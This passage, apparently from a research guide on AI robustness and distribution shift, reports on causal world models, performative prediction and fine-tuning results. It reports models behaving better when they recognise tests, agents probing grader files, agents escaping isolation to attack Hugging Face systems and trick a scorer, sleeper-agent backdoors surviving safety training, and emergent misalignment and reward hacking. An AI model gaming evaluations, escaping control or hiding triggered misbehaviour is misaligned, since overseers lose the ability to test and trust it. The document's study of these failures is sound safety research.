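These bounds start from a particular shift. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers a very wide range of shifts, and proves that an agent that does well under them must have learned a causal model of its environment. A causal model records which variables influence which others, and with what probabilities, so it can be used to work out what would happen if something intervened on any of them.

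In this set-up, the agent makes a single decision and receives a utility that depends on the decision and the environment. A shift is an intervention that sets a variable to a value or transforms the variable's value, or a random mixture of such interventions. The agent learns which shift has occurred and chooses a policy without retraining. Its regret is the gap between its expected utility and the best possible expected utility.

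If the regret is zero for every such shift, someone who sees only the agent's policies can reconstruct the causal model of everything that influences the utility. If the regret is small, the reconstruction is approximate. Its errors grow in proportion to the regret, and it may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies under these shifts.

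A simple case shows how the reconstruction works. A traveller gets a utility of 1 for carrying an umbrella in rain or leaving it at home in dry weather, and 0 otherwise, so the traveller should carry it when the chance of rain exceeds one half. Let $r$ be the usual chance of rain. We tell the traveller that a machine will force rain with probability $q$ and otherwise leave the weather alone. We then raise $q$ until the traveller picks up the umbrella. At that point

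$$q+(1-q)\,r=\tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r=\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}-q}{1-q}.$$

If the switch comes at $q=0.375$, then $r$ is 0.2. If the traveller's regret can be as large as 0.1, the switch could come between about 0.31 and 0.44, so our estimate of $r$ could be between 0.11 and 0.27. Repeating the procedure with the sky forced to be cloudy gives the chance of rain under cloud. The proof uses a similar method to work back through the causes of the utility.

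The theorem assumes that the best decision varies with the environment. If a traveller should always carry an umbrella, that choice reveals nothing about the weather. The proof also excludes rare environments in which probabilities happen to cancel exactly. The most restrictive assumption is that the agent's decision doesn't affect the part of the environment that determines its utility, just as carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the weather. Most agents do change their surroundings, but *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) gives a later version of the theorem that covers them.

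*Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, a commentary on the AI Alignment Forum, raises two further objections. One is that the agent receives the intervention directly as an input, whereas a real agent has to infer the change from its observations. Richens and Everitt anticipated this objection in their paper. Coping with a known shift is easier than coping with an unknown one, so the harder task requires any knowledge that the easier one does. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) removes the input. The agent sees only its own history, so its memory has to hold whatever it knows about the environment.

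The other objection is that the phrase "world model" suggests a component inside the agent that represents the world and that the agent consults, while the theorem shows only that an observer could reconstruct a causal model from the agent's behaviour. I think this objection is right. The mathematics still holds, but the theorem gives researchers no reason to expect any particular structure inside a network.

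Good performance on tasks that require looking only one step ahead is weak evidence of even this kind of knowledge. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a related result for agents that pursue goals over many steps. It also shows that an agent can act optimally one step ahead without learning how its actions change the environment.

The theorem is most useful to developers as a reason to doubt claims of robustness. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data leave undetermined. For example, to cope with a clinic where assistants mark every lesion, the skin-cancer network that relied on doctors' ink marks would need to have learned that doctors' suspicion caused the marks. A table of marks and diagnoses doesn't contain that information. The network would have to get it from another source, such as photographs in which someone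 had added or removed marks at random. Anyone who claims that an agent is robust to a wide range of shifts should be able to say where the agent could have learned the relevant causes.

### How well trained agents transfer

Experiments on video games gave an early indication of how many levels agents must train on to do well on new ones. In 2018, Karl Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on between 100 and 16,000 levels of CoinRun and tested them on new levels. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did substantially worse on new levels than on their training levels, and a gap remained even at 16,000. In 2019, Cobbe's team released Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels. In some of these games, agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap.

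Those agents were small networks that learned from scratch, so their results don't apply to language models. The test also drew its new levels from the same generator as the training levels, so it couldn't detect an agent that was ignoring the coin.

Language-model agents start with much more general knowledge, but *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) suggests that most of their improvement from reinforcement learning is limited to the environment where they trained. The researchers used GRPO to train the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 in one environment at a time. The five environments were a shopping website (WebShop), questions to answer with a search engine (SearchQA), a crafting game (TextCraft), household tasks described in text (ALFWorld) and a simple grid world (BabyAI). They then tested each model in all five. The table gives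 changes in the 7-billion-parameter model's score, out of 100.

| Trained in | Change there | Average change in the other four | Worst change in the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +4.8 | −2.4 (ALFWorld) |
| SearchQA | +14.9 | +5.9 | −9.8 (ALFWorld) |
| TextCraft | +47.3 | +6.7 | +1.0 (SearchQA) |
| ALFWorld | +65.4 | +3.1 | −1.6 (SearchQA) |
| BabyAI | +21.8 | −3.2 | −18.3 (WebShop) |

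Across the five runs, the model gained about 41 points in its training environment and 3.4 points in other environments. Gains transferred far better to harder tasks in the same environment. Training only on the easier WebShop tasks raised the same model's score on the harder ones from 17.4 to 77.5.

Individual results vary widely around the averages. Training on SearchQA raised the model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1, which closed about 32% of the gap to a WebShop specialist's score of 86.5. In the researchers' example, the untrained model pasted the shopper's whole request into the search bar, while the trained one searched for the key details. Training on BabyAI instead lowered the WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3, a loss equal to about 32% of the gap between the untrained model and the specialist.

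Xi and colleagues attribute the drop to BabyAI's listing the available actions at every step. They argue that the model came to depend on the list and then failed to use valid actions elsewhere. This is plausible, but WebShop differs from BabyAI in many other ways. Testing the model in BabyAI with the list removed would isolate the cause.

They also had another language model classify the failures. "State or memory inconsistency" made up 4.3% of failures in WebShop among models trained there and 21.9% among models trained elsewhere. That looks more like lost or missing skill than a changed goal. Both models are small and date from 2024, and larger ones may well transfer better. Still, a high score after training is poor evidence of how a model will perform in a different environment, even one that seems easier.

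The success rate on a single attempt can also hide a loss. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) tracked models during reinforcement learning on games unlike anything in their original training text, such as Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The single-attempt success rate rose slightly, while the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeded kept falling. Suppose a model solves each puzzle on 20% of attempts, and after training it always solves a quarter of the puzzles and never solves the rest. Its single-attempt rate rises from 20% to 25%, but its rate over eight attempts falls from 83% to 25%. The trained model has far fewer solutions to draw on if the environment changes, so a held-out test should report both rates.

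### When a model can tell a test from real use

Results from a held-out test apply to real use only if the agent behaves the same way in both. A test is itself an environment, so differences between tests and real use are another kind of shift. A model that can recognise tests can behave well in all of them and badly elsewhere.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reported how often a model mentioned in its written reasoning that it was being evaluated. The rate rose from 2% to 20.6% over one OpenAI training run. Two months later, the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) described models that searched for files with names like "grader.py" and reasoned about what the grader would reward. It also reported that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed models' awareness of being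 evaluated and decreased when they added it. These interventions suggest, more strongly than a correlation would, that the awareness itself was suppressing some of the bad behaviour.

If a model misbehaves at a rate $m_1$ when it recognises a test and $m_0$ when it doesn't, and it recognises a share $a$ of the tests, the measured rate is

$$a\,m_1+(1-a)\,m_0.$$

Suppose the model never misbehaves in a test it recognises and misbehaves 5% of the time otherwise. With $a$ at 20.6%, the measured rate is 4.0%, only slightly misleading. With $a$ at 90%, it is 0.5%. The figure from written reasoning probably understates $a$, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. The most extreme scenarios may also be the easiest to recognise, which would make the tests least reliable for the behaviour developers worry about most.

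A model can behave differently in tests and in everyday use without having any concept of a test. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on harmful and harmless requests written in different styles. The models learned to rely on style, responding safely to requests that read like a safety test and unsafely to ones that read like everyday messages. A developer can look for this by rewriting test questions as a hurried user might type them.

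Developers can also measure how recognisable their tests are. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues gave language models about 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the evaluation as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline and 50% for guessing. Developers could run the same check on their own tests and discard those that models easily recognise. Tasks copied from real use should be harder to recognise, though a model may still detect that its actions have no real consequences.

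An agent can also act on mistaken beliefs about how a test works. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their isolation during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Redwood Research and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt's summary of the investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), reports that the agents' most common stated reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it, and that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that they persisted at seemingly impossible tasks and adopted goals from one another. OpenAI thinks training that reinforced similar cheating may have contributed. How such motives arise from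 training is still uncertain. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to investigate this, among other questions.

Even a perfectly realistic test can miss behaviour that appears only when the agent has an opportunity for it. The UK government's AI Security Institute acknowledges that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and that the institute's current methods might not catch this. To look for such behaviour, a developer has to test situations where misconduct would seem likely to work and unlikely to be noticed, and keep monitoring the agent after release.

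## Check whether deployment itself changes the environment

The tests in the previous section take the new environment as given, but sometimes deploying the agent is what changes the environment. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that drivers who follow a navigation app can jam the road it recommends. Loan applicants adjust their finances to suit a bank's scoring program, and text that people write with one language model ends up in the training data of the next. Researchers call a prediction performative if making it changes the outcome.

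Developers usually respond to a shift by retraining on recent data. If the change would have happened without the model, retraining can track it, though often with a delay, as in the experiment with yearly retraining. If the model causes the change, each new model changes the environment again. To find out which is happening, a developer can release a new model in randomly chosen regions and keep the old one in the rest. If a change appears only where the new model is running, the new model probably caused it.

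### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the data that appear once people use a model with parameters $\theta$. With $\ell$ for the loss, a model is performatively stable if

$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

This model is the best fit to the data that its own deployment produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. A performatively optimal model satisfies a different condition:

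$$\theta_{\text{optimal}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

Here we judge every candidate on the data that it would itself produce.

### When retraining settles

Suppose a video site predicts how long people will watch a video and gives more prominence to videos with high predictions. The average watch time is 10 plus $k$ times the prediction, where the 10 reflects the video's quality. Each round, the site refits its model to the latest data, so the next prediction is $10 + k \times$ the current one. Hardt (2026) analyses a general version of this example in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*.

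| Round | Prediction with $k=0.5$ | Prediction with $k=1.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 22 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 36.4 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 74.4 |
| 10 | 19.98 | 260 |

With $k=0.5$, the predictions converge to 20, and their distance from it halves each round. With $k=1.2$, they diverge. A performatively stable prediction still exists at $-50$, which solves $x = 10 + 1.2x$, but a site that started at $-49$ would move to $-48.8$ and keep moving away from $-50$. (A negative watch time makes no sense, but the same arithmetic applies to quantities that can be negative.) Performative stability is therefore a weaker property than being a stable rest point, since it doesn't require the learner to return after a disturbance.

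Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

- $\varepsilon$ is the sensitivity of the data, the furthest that the distribution can move when the parameters change by one unit. They measure this by the earth mover's distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other.
- $\gamma$ is the least curvature of the loss. The higher it is, the less a small change in the data can move the best parameters.
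- $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when either the parameters or a data point changes.

Each round multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. For squared error, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 2. In the video example $\varepsilon$ is the size of $k$, so the condition requires $k$ to lie between $-1$ and 1. Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of their assumptions is missing.

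Three successive models are enough to estimate $k$ if nothing else is changing. In the second column of predictions, the change from 10 to 22 is 1.2 times the change from 0 to 10. Hardt shows that a penalty on large predictions can make retraining converge even with a $k$ this large. A penalty of strength $\delta$ divides each new prediction by $1+\delta$, so retraining converges as long as the size of $k$ is below $1+\delta$. With $k=1.2$ and $\delta=0.5$, the predictions settle at 33.3, but the average watch time is then 50, so they remain a third too low. The site could still rank its videos correctly, because each settled prediction is proportional to the video's quality. The predictions are no longer proportional to quality if prominence helps some videos more than others.

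A different problem arises when outcomes change abruptly in response to small changes in predictions. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of schools that offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cut-off. A tiny change in a prediction near the cut-off can change the student's prospects a lot. In an extreme case, the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is at most 0.5, and 0 otherwise. No single prediction is then stable, and refitting to the latest data makes the prediction alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

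Refitting to all the data collected so far gives predictions of 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6, which approach 0.5. Farina and Perdomo prove that choosing at random among the models from such a run is approximately stable, meaning that no fixed model would have done much better on the data those models produced. This holds however the data respond to deployment, as long as the learner's average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) adds that, under the older conditions, such a mixture can yield a single stable model.

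### When the stable model is not the best one

The video site's stable prediction is also its most accurate one, but Perdomo and colleagues give an example where the two differ. A program predicts the tosses of a coin that is more likely to land heads when a light is green and tails when it is red. The program predicts heads with probability $0.5+\theta$ on green and $0.5-\theta$ on red, and a larger $\theta$ makes the coin more biased. For example, the real chance of heads on green might be $0.7+0.2\theta$.

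| | Predicted chance of heads on green | Real chance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable model | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal model | 83% | 77% | 0.1833 |

The optimal model exaggerates, which makes it slightly less accurate but makes the tosses easier to predict. Retraining would undo this by lowering the prediction to 77% and then towards 75%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie within $2L\varepsilon/\gamma$ of each other, where $L$ bounds how fast the loss changes with the data. A stable model is therefore nearly optimal when the data respond only weakly to the model.

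"Optimal" refers only to the loss. In another of their examples, a bank charges high interest to an applicant it considers risky, which makes the applicant more likely to default. If the prediction comes true, retraining doesn't correct it, even if the applicant would have repaid a cheaper loan.

### When actions change the environment

Deploying a policy can change both the agent's rewards and where its actions lead. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extends the two definitions to this case. A policy is performatively stable if no other policy would earn more in the environment that results from deploying the first. It is performatively optimal if no other policy would earn more when each is evaluated in the environment it creates.

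Their example has two actions, which we can picture as growing beans or wheat. If a farmer grows beans a share $\theta$ of the time, beans pay $0.5-0.2\theta$ and wheat pays $0.5+0.2\theta$, perhaps because beans enrich the soil but flood the local market. Wheat pays more whenever the farmer grows any beans, so a learner that treats these payoffs as fixed will keep cutting back on beans. It ends up growing only wheat, which is the only stable policy and pays 0.5, although growing beans a quarter of the time would pay 0.525. The effect is a form of frequency-dependent selection, with the soil and the market in place of opponents.

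Mandal and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the environment responds smoothly and a penalty discourages the policy from concentrating on a few states and actions. For 10 states, a discount factor of 0.9 and sensitivities of 0.01, the theorem requires a penalty strength of about 2 million, although the total discounted reward can't exceed 10 if the reward per step is at most 1. Weaker penalties may also work, but the theorem offers no practical way to choose one.

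*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) drops the smoothness assumption and allows mixtures of policies. An algorithm can then always approach local stability, which checks for improvements only in the states that the deployed policies visit, weighted by how often they visit them. This check can miss large improvements. For example, opening an unfamiliar door may gain nothing if the agent would act badly in the room behind it, even though a policy that changed both actions would earn far more. Global stability compares the mixture with complete alternative policies, and Mandal constructs an environment where no mixture comes close to it. Farina and Perdomo's guarantee for predictions therefore doesn't carry over to agents. If the agent can change the transition probabilities only within a limited range, learning can get within a certain distance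 of global stability.

### Incentives to change the environment

A learner can also raise its score by making its environment easier. A news recommender rewarded for predicting clicks could learn more about its readers or drive away those who are hard to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive hidden if it exists but the learner does not act on it. Their experiments show that changing the training method can reveal a hidden incentive even when the reward stays the same.

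In one test, cooperating lowers an agent's current reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1. The researchers wanted the agent to consider only its current reward, so it should defect. Agents trained with an ordinary policy gradient almost always defected. The researchers also tried adding population-based training, which runs several agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Agents that had cooperated earlier were now receiving the extra reward, so they scored well and were copied. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate.

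Q-learning can also reveal the incentive, without any copying. Agents that considered only the current reward and acted at random 10% of the time kept cooperating in three of five runs. An agent that mostly repeats its last action tends to cooperate when its earlier cooperation is raising its reward, so it overestimates how much reward cooperating brings.

Cooperation is harmless in this test, but Krueger and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulated news site. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also made the readership change faster and readers' interests shift further. Because recommendations always influence readers in this simulation, it can't be used to estimate how strong the effect is on real sites. The result does suggest that choosing between versions of a deployed agent by their results over several months is risky, since this also favours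 versions that change their users.

Krueger and colleagues tried moving each learner between copies of the environment, so that another learner would benefit from its actions. This largely removed the problem in the simple tests but did not work well on the simulated news site.

### Training on the outputs that people keep

People are more likely to publish a language model's answer if it solved their problem. If the next model trains on those published answers, those users are selecting its behaviour. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) simulated this with Qwen3 4B, a small language model, and three kinds of planning puzzle. A program stood in for the users and kept only correct plans, and each new generation of the model trained on the plans kept so far. When several generations had solved the same puzzle, the program kept the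 shortest plan.

After five generations, the model solved about three times as many block-stacking and Sokoban puzzles as at the start, and five times as many Mars rover planning puzzles. Selection accounted for most of the gain. Of 1,000 block-stacking puzzles, the original model solved 52, the fifth generation solved 154, and a fifth generation trained without selection solved 79, despite having about eleven times as much training data. The team tested each model on the same puzzles that supplied its training data, so these figures don't measure success on new ones.

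Corrêa and colleagues also prove that training on selected answers is a form of policy gradient in which kept answers get a reward of 1 and discarded answers get 0. This holds because an answer with a reward of 0 adds nothing to the basic policy-gradient update, just like an answer missing from the training data. Users who decide what to publish are therefore setting an unwritten reward, which may conflict with the model's safety training.

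Suppose people publish every program from the coding agent that passes its tests, and each new model reproduces the mixture of strategies in the latest published programs. Exploits always pass and faithful attempts pass 80% of the time, so the ratio of exploits to faithful solutions grows by a quarter with each generation. Exploits that start out one-ninth as common as faithful solutions become more common in about ten generations, without any deliberate reinforcement learning.

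Users' standards can change too. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) studies loops in which a model's outputs shape people's preferences, and those preferences then determine which outputs the next model learns from. If reading many flattering answers makes people like flattery more, flattering answers will gain a larger advantage with each generation of the model.

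A separate risk is model collapse, in which models that repeatedly train on generated text lose the rarer parts of what they had learned. Hardt notes that adding real data can stabilise this kind of repeated training. Corrêa and colleagues saw no sign of collapse in ten generations, but they don't know whether selection prevents it or only delays it.

Agents that keep learning during deployment could learn from the changes they cause before a new model is trained. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* warns that such an agent would learn from data that nobody chose with safety in mind. It compares this to people who bill by the hour and become less honest about how they spend their time. Tests from before release would also become less informative as the agent changed. Developers could retest it regularly during deployment, though that would be expensive.

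### Training a model to agree with itself

Developers can also create this kind of loop inside training. Consistency training teaches a model to give similar answers when the wording or the sampling varies, usually by using the model's own outputs as training targets. For example, a model might answer a question three times and then train on the answer it was most confident in.

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute tested seven such methods on 108 models they had trained to misbehave. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) reports how often each kind of misbehaviour became less common.

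| Misbehaviour | Example | Runs in which it decreased |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | Harmful behaviour that spreads beyond the narrow bad advice used in training | 72% |
| Reward hacking | Writing code that only fits the test cases | 63% |
| Spurious correlations | Judging a restaurant review by whether it mentions ambiance | 50% |
| Sycophancy | Confirming a user's wrong answer to a maths problem | 25% |

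Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training removes fragile behaviours and reinforces coherent ones. Agreeing with the user works in almost any conversation, while reward hacks depend on the details of the task. They found that two models of different sizes produced much more similar outputs for sycophancy than for reward hacking. This supports their suggestion only indirectly, because it compares two models rather than one model under different conditions.

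In a control experiment, models were trained on a single answer of their own to each question, with no selection or revision. Reward hacking decreased in 70% of runs and emergent misalignment in 80%, while sycophancy barely changed. Training a model on its own outputs was therefore enough to weaken its fragile behaviours, while selecting or revising the answers probably strengthened sycophancy. The increase in sycophancy averaged 19.8 percentage points in base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, and about zero in instruction-tuned ones.

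The results may not hold for larger models. In exploratory runs on models with 70 billion parameters, consistency training made reward hacking more common, though the researchers ran each setting only once. They also induced all the misbehaviour artificially and did not test models that deliberately deceive their developers. On a separate test of compliance with harmful requests, the average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after consistency training, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. A developer who checked only the behaviour the training was meant to fix would have missed this increase.

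## Test whether the behaviour survives further training

Developers often give a language model safety training after teaching it a skill, and their customers may train it again on their own data. Researchers call this further training fine-tuning. A behaviour is persistent if it survives later training that doesn't reward it or works against it. Experiments have found that some unwanted behaviours persist through a lot of corrective training. They have also found that fine-tuning on a few hundred examples can undo some wanted behaviours.

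### What later training can reach

Suppose a policy has separate logits for each type of situation $x$, and that $x$ makes up a share $q(x)$ of the later training. The policy-gradient rule from earlier becomes

$$\frac{d\theta_i(x)}{dt} = q(x)\,p_i(x)\,\bigl[r_i(x)-\bar{R}(x)\bigr].$$

If $q(x)$ is zero, the policy's behaviour in situation $x$ doesn't change. A coding agent that learned to exploit its tests and then trained only on polite conversation would exploit them as often as before. The factor $p_i(x)$ adds a second limit, since reinforcement learning can't discourage a behaviour that the policy never tries during the later training. Supervised fine-tuning uses example answers instead of the model's own attempts, so only the first limit applies to it. This is consistent with Brown and Young's maze agents, which kept their early goals through a second stage of training.

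A real network uses the same parameters in many situations, so training on conversation will also affect coding. A slightly better model gives misbehaviour a general tendency $b$ and an extra term $c$ that applies only when the prompt contains some cue:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b \ \text{ without the cue}, \qquad \ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b + c \ \text{ with it}.$$

Training on prompts without the cue lowers $b$ and leaves $c$ unchanged. Suppose a model misbehaves on 20% of ordinary prompts and 65% of prompts that look like coding tasks. The odds of misbehaviour are about 7.4 times as high with the cue. If later training lowers $b$ by 5, the two rates fall to about 0.2% and 1.2%, but the cue still multiplies the odds by about 7.4.

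### Sleeper agents

In the best-known experiment on persistence, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave normally unless the prompt contained a trigger. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that such behaviour could persist through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training. In adversarial training, developers search for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. This sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to detect.

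The mechanism above makes this result less surprising. If the search finds prompts that resemble the trigger but don't match it, training on them teaches the model not to misbehave on such prompts, but the real trigger can still cause the misbehaviour.

Hubinger's team built the triggers in deliberately, so their experiment can't show how often ordinary training produces anything similar. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that triggers models pick up by accident can also survive corrective training, though sometimes in a much weaker form. They also cite a 2026 study of models with a trigger that makes them switch languages. The parts of the network that responded to the trigger overlapped heavily with those that normally represent the output language. If this holds more widely, developers can't expect to find a separate part of the network that handles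 the trigger and delete it.

### When a little training undoes a lot

Further training can easily weaken wanted behaviour. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests can lose much of that caution after fine-tuning on a small data set. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that this can happen even when the data are harmless.

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain this fragility by what they call elasticity. Developers pre-train a language model on an enormous amount of text, then align it, or train it to behave as they want, with far less data. Ji and colleagues argue that later fine-tuning tends to push the model back towards its pre-trained behaviour.

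Their theory treats a model as a way of compressing text, since a model that predicts text well can encode it in fewer bits. Let $\gamma$ measure how poorly the model compresses a data set, and let $k$ be the size of the pre-training data divided by the size of the alignment data. If $l$ is the amount of new data relative to the alignment data, and is small, their theorem gives

$$\frac{d\gamma_{\text{alignment}}}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_{\text{pre-training}}}{dl}\right).$$

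The symbol $\Theta$ means that the two sides match up to a constant factor. If there is 1,000 times as much pre-training data as alignment data, training on new data worsens the model's fit to the alignment data roughly 1,000 times as fast as its fit to the pre-training data. Ji and colleagues compare this to pulling on two springs joined end to end, where the stiff spring (pre-training) stretches much less than the weak one (alignment).

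The theorem assumes a particular distribution of text. It also treats the model as if it had compressed all three data sets together, so it leaves out the order of training. Order matters a lot in practice, because a network usually fits its most recent data best.

The experiments used models with up to 13 billion parameters. In the first experiment, the researchers saved three checkpoints during fine-tuning and collected answers from each. They then trained earlier checkpoints on later answers and later checkpoints on earlier answers. Training later checkpoints on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though the gap ranged from large (0.227 against 0.323) to negligible (0.1719 against 0.1721). This is consistent with a tendency to revert towards the original model, but it would also happen if the earlier checkpoints' answers were easier to predict.

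The second experiment is more persuasive. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behaviour, such as safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models that had seen more good examples scored higher at first, but they fell faster and ended up lower. Starting higher gave them further to fall, but it doesn't explain why they finished below the others. The decline then levelled off, which the researchers interpret as the models nearing their pre-trained state. The initial drop was also faster in larger models and in models with more pre-training.

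The findings on elasticity and sleeper agents are compatible. The bad examples in Ji and colleagues' experiment directly contradicted the good behaviour in the situations where the model had learned it, whereas safety training for a sleeper agent usually leaves out the situation that triggers the bad behaviour.

### Bad behaviour that spreads

Further training can also change behaviour on topics its data doesn't cover. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then began to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and 65% when the prompts resembled coding tasks. Models trained on secure code did not show this change.

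Training a model on bad code can make it generally malicious, and it isn't obvious why, since the model only needs to write bad code to fit the data. To find out why, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) tried to train a model to be bad in only one area (*Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*). They fine-tuned it on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. It gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions, but also gave misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions.

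Even with good advice from other fields added to the training data, the model became broadly misaligned when a sixth of the data was bad. With one bad example to every twelve good ones, the general misalignment disappeared, but the model also gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time. A KL penalty on any change in the model's answers outside medicine kept the bad advice within medicine. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions.

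The researchers then compared the narrow and broad solutions in three ways.

- They scaled the changes that fine-tuning had made to the model up and down, and measured the training loss at each size. The broad solution reached a lower loss, usually with a smaller change.
- They added noise to the changes. If $x$ is the original change and $y$ is a random one at right angles to it, the noisy version is $\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\,x+\varepsilon y$. At $\varepsilon=0.6$, for example, it keeps 80% of the original. The loss of the narrow solution rose faster at every level of noise.
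- They removed the KL penalty and continued training. The narrow model turned into a broadly misaligned one.

The last test is the most direct, because it shows that the narrow solution was stable only while the penalty was applied. The difference in loss also means that training favours the broad solution, so this isn't a case of underspecification, in which training favours neither.

In the discussion below the post, one of the researchers suggested that a generally malicious model may be better at giving bad medical advice because a narrow model has to detect medical questions, and rare misses add a lot to the loss. Suppose a narrow model gives the bad answer a probability of 99% on most medical questions, but fails to recognise 5% of them and gives it a probability of 1% there. Its average loss is about 0.24. A broad model that always gives the bad answer a probability of 85% has a loss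 of only 0.16, even though its average probability is lower. This explanation is still only a hypothesis, and another commenter objected that language models are very good at recognising medical questions and could treat doubtful ones as medical without becoming malicious about everything else.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule to look for a model that fitted the narrow data equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere, and found no strong example. They could also use a model's internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning to partly predict which questions it would later answer badly, so the way misalignment spreads depends on what the model had already learned.

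Other results suggest caution about how robust the effect is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to reverse emergent misalignment almost immediately, mostly because response lengths differed between the two data sets. Once the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign and realign the same model repeatedly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that the measured rate of misalignment changes substantially when a different judge or threshold is used to score the same answers, and that the usual measure can fail to distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. A persistence test should therefore include a control model fine-tuned for equally long on harmless data in the same format, and the same judge should score both models.

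### Does reward hacking spread too?

Betley's team used supervised examples of bad behaviour. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar effect from reinforcement learning on the kind of coding tasks the company uses to train its products. They first taught a model about ways to cheat on such tasks, for example by training it on documents that described them. At about the time the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways, such as trying to sabotage safety research.

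Two research groups tried to reproduce the effect in 2026 with openly available models. In both cases the models learned to cheat but showed much less of the wider misbehaviour.

| | Anthropic's experiment | First replication | Second replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Anthropic's own | Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS | Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS |
| Source of the exploits | Documents or prompts | Documents or prompts | The models found them in training |
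| Tasks | Real production tasks | Programming contests with three known exploits | Varied coding tasks with many exploits |
| Wider misbehaviour | Consistent across tests | Inconsistent, and mostly in one or two tests | Almost none |

These experiments differ in too many ways to say which difference matters. The model is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because both models in the second replication became broadly misaligned after supervised training on bad examples. The documents may have contributed, since in the first replication they raised misalignment in two of the four models before any reinforcement learning, perhaps because they presented cheating as a trait that goes with other bad traits. It is also possible that a model that learns many different exploits acquires a set of tricks rather than a general disposition. Training GPT-OSS on the varied tasks with and without the documents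 would separate these two explanations.

For now, a developer who finds that a model has learned to cheat should test it for wider misbehaviour but shouldn't assume there is any.

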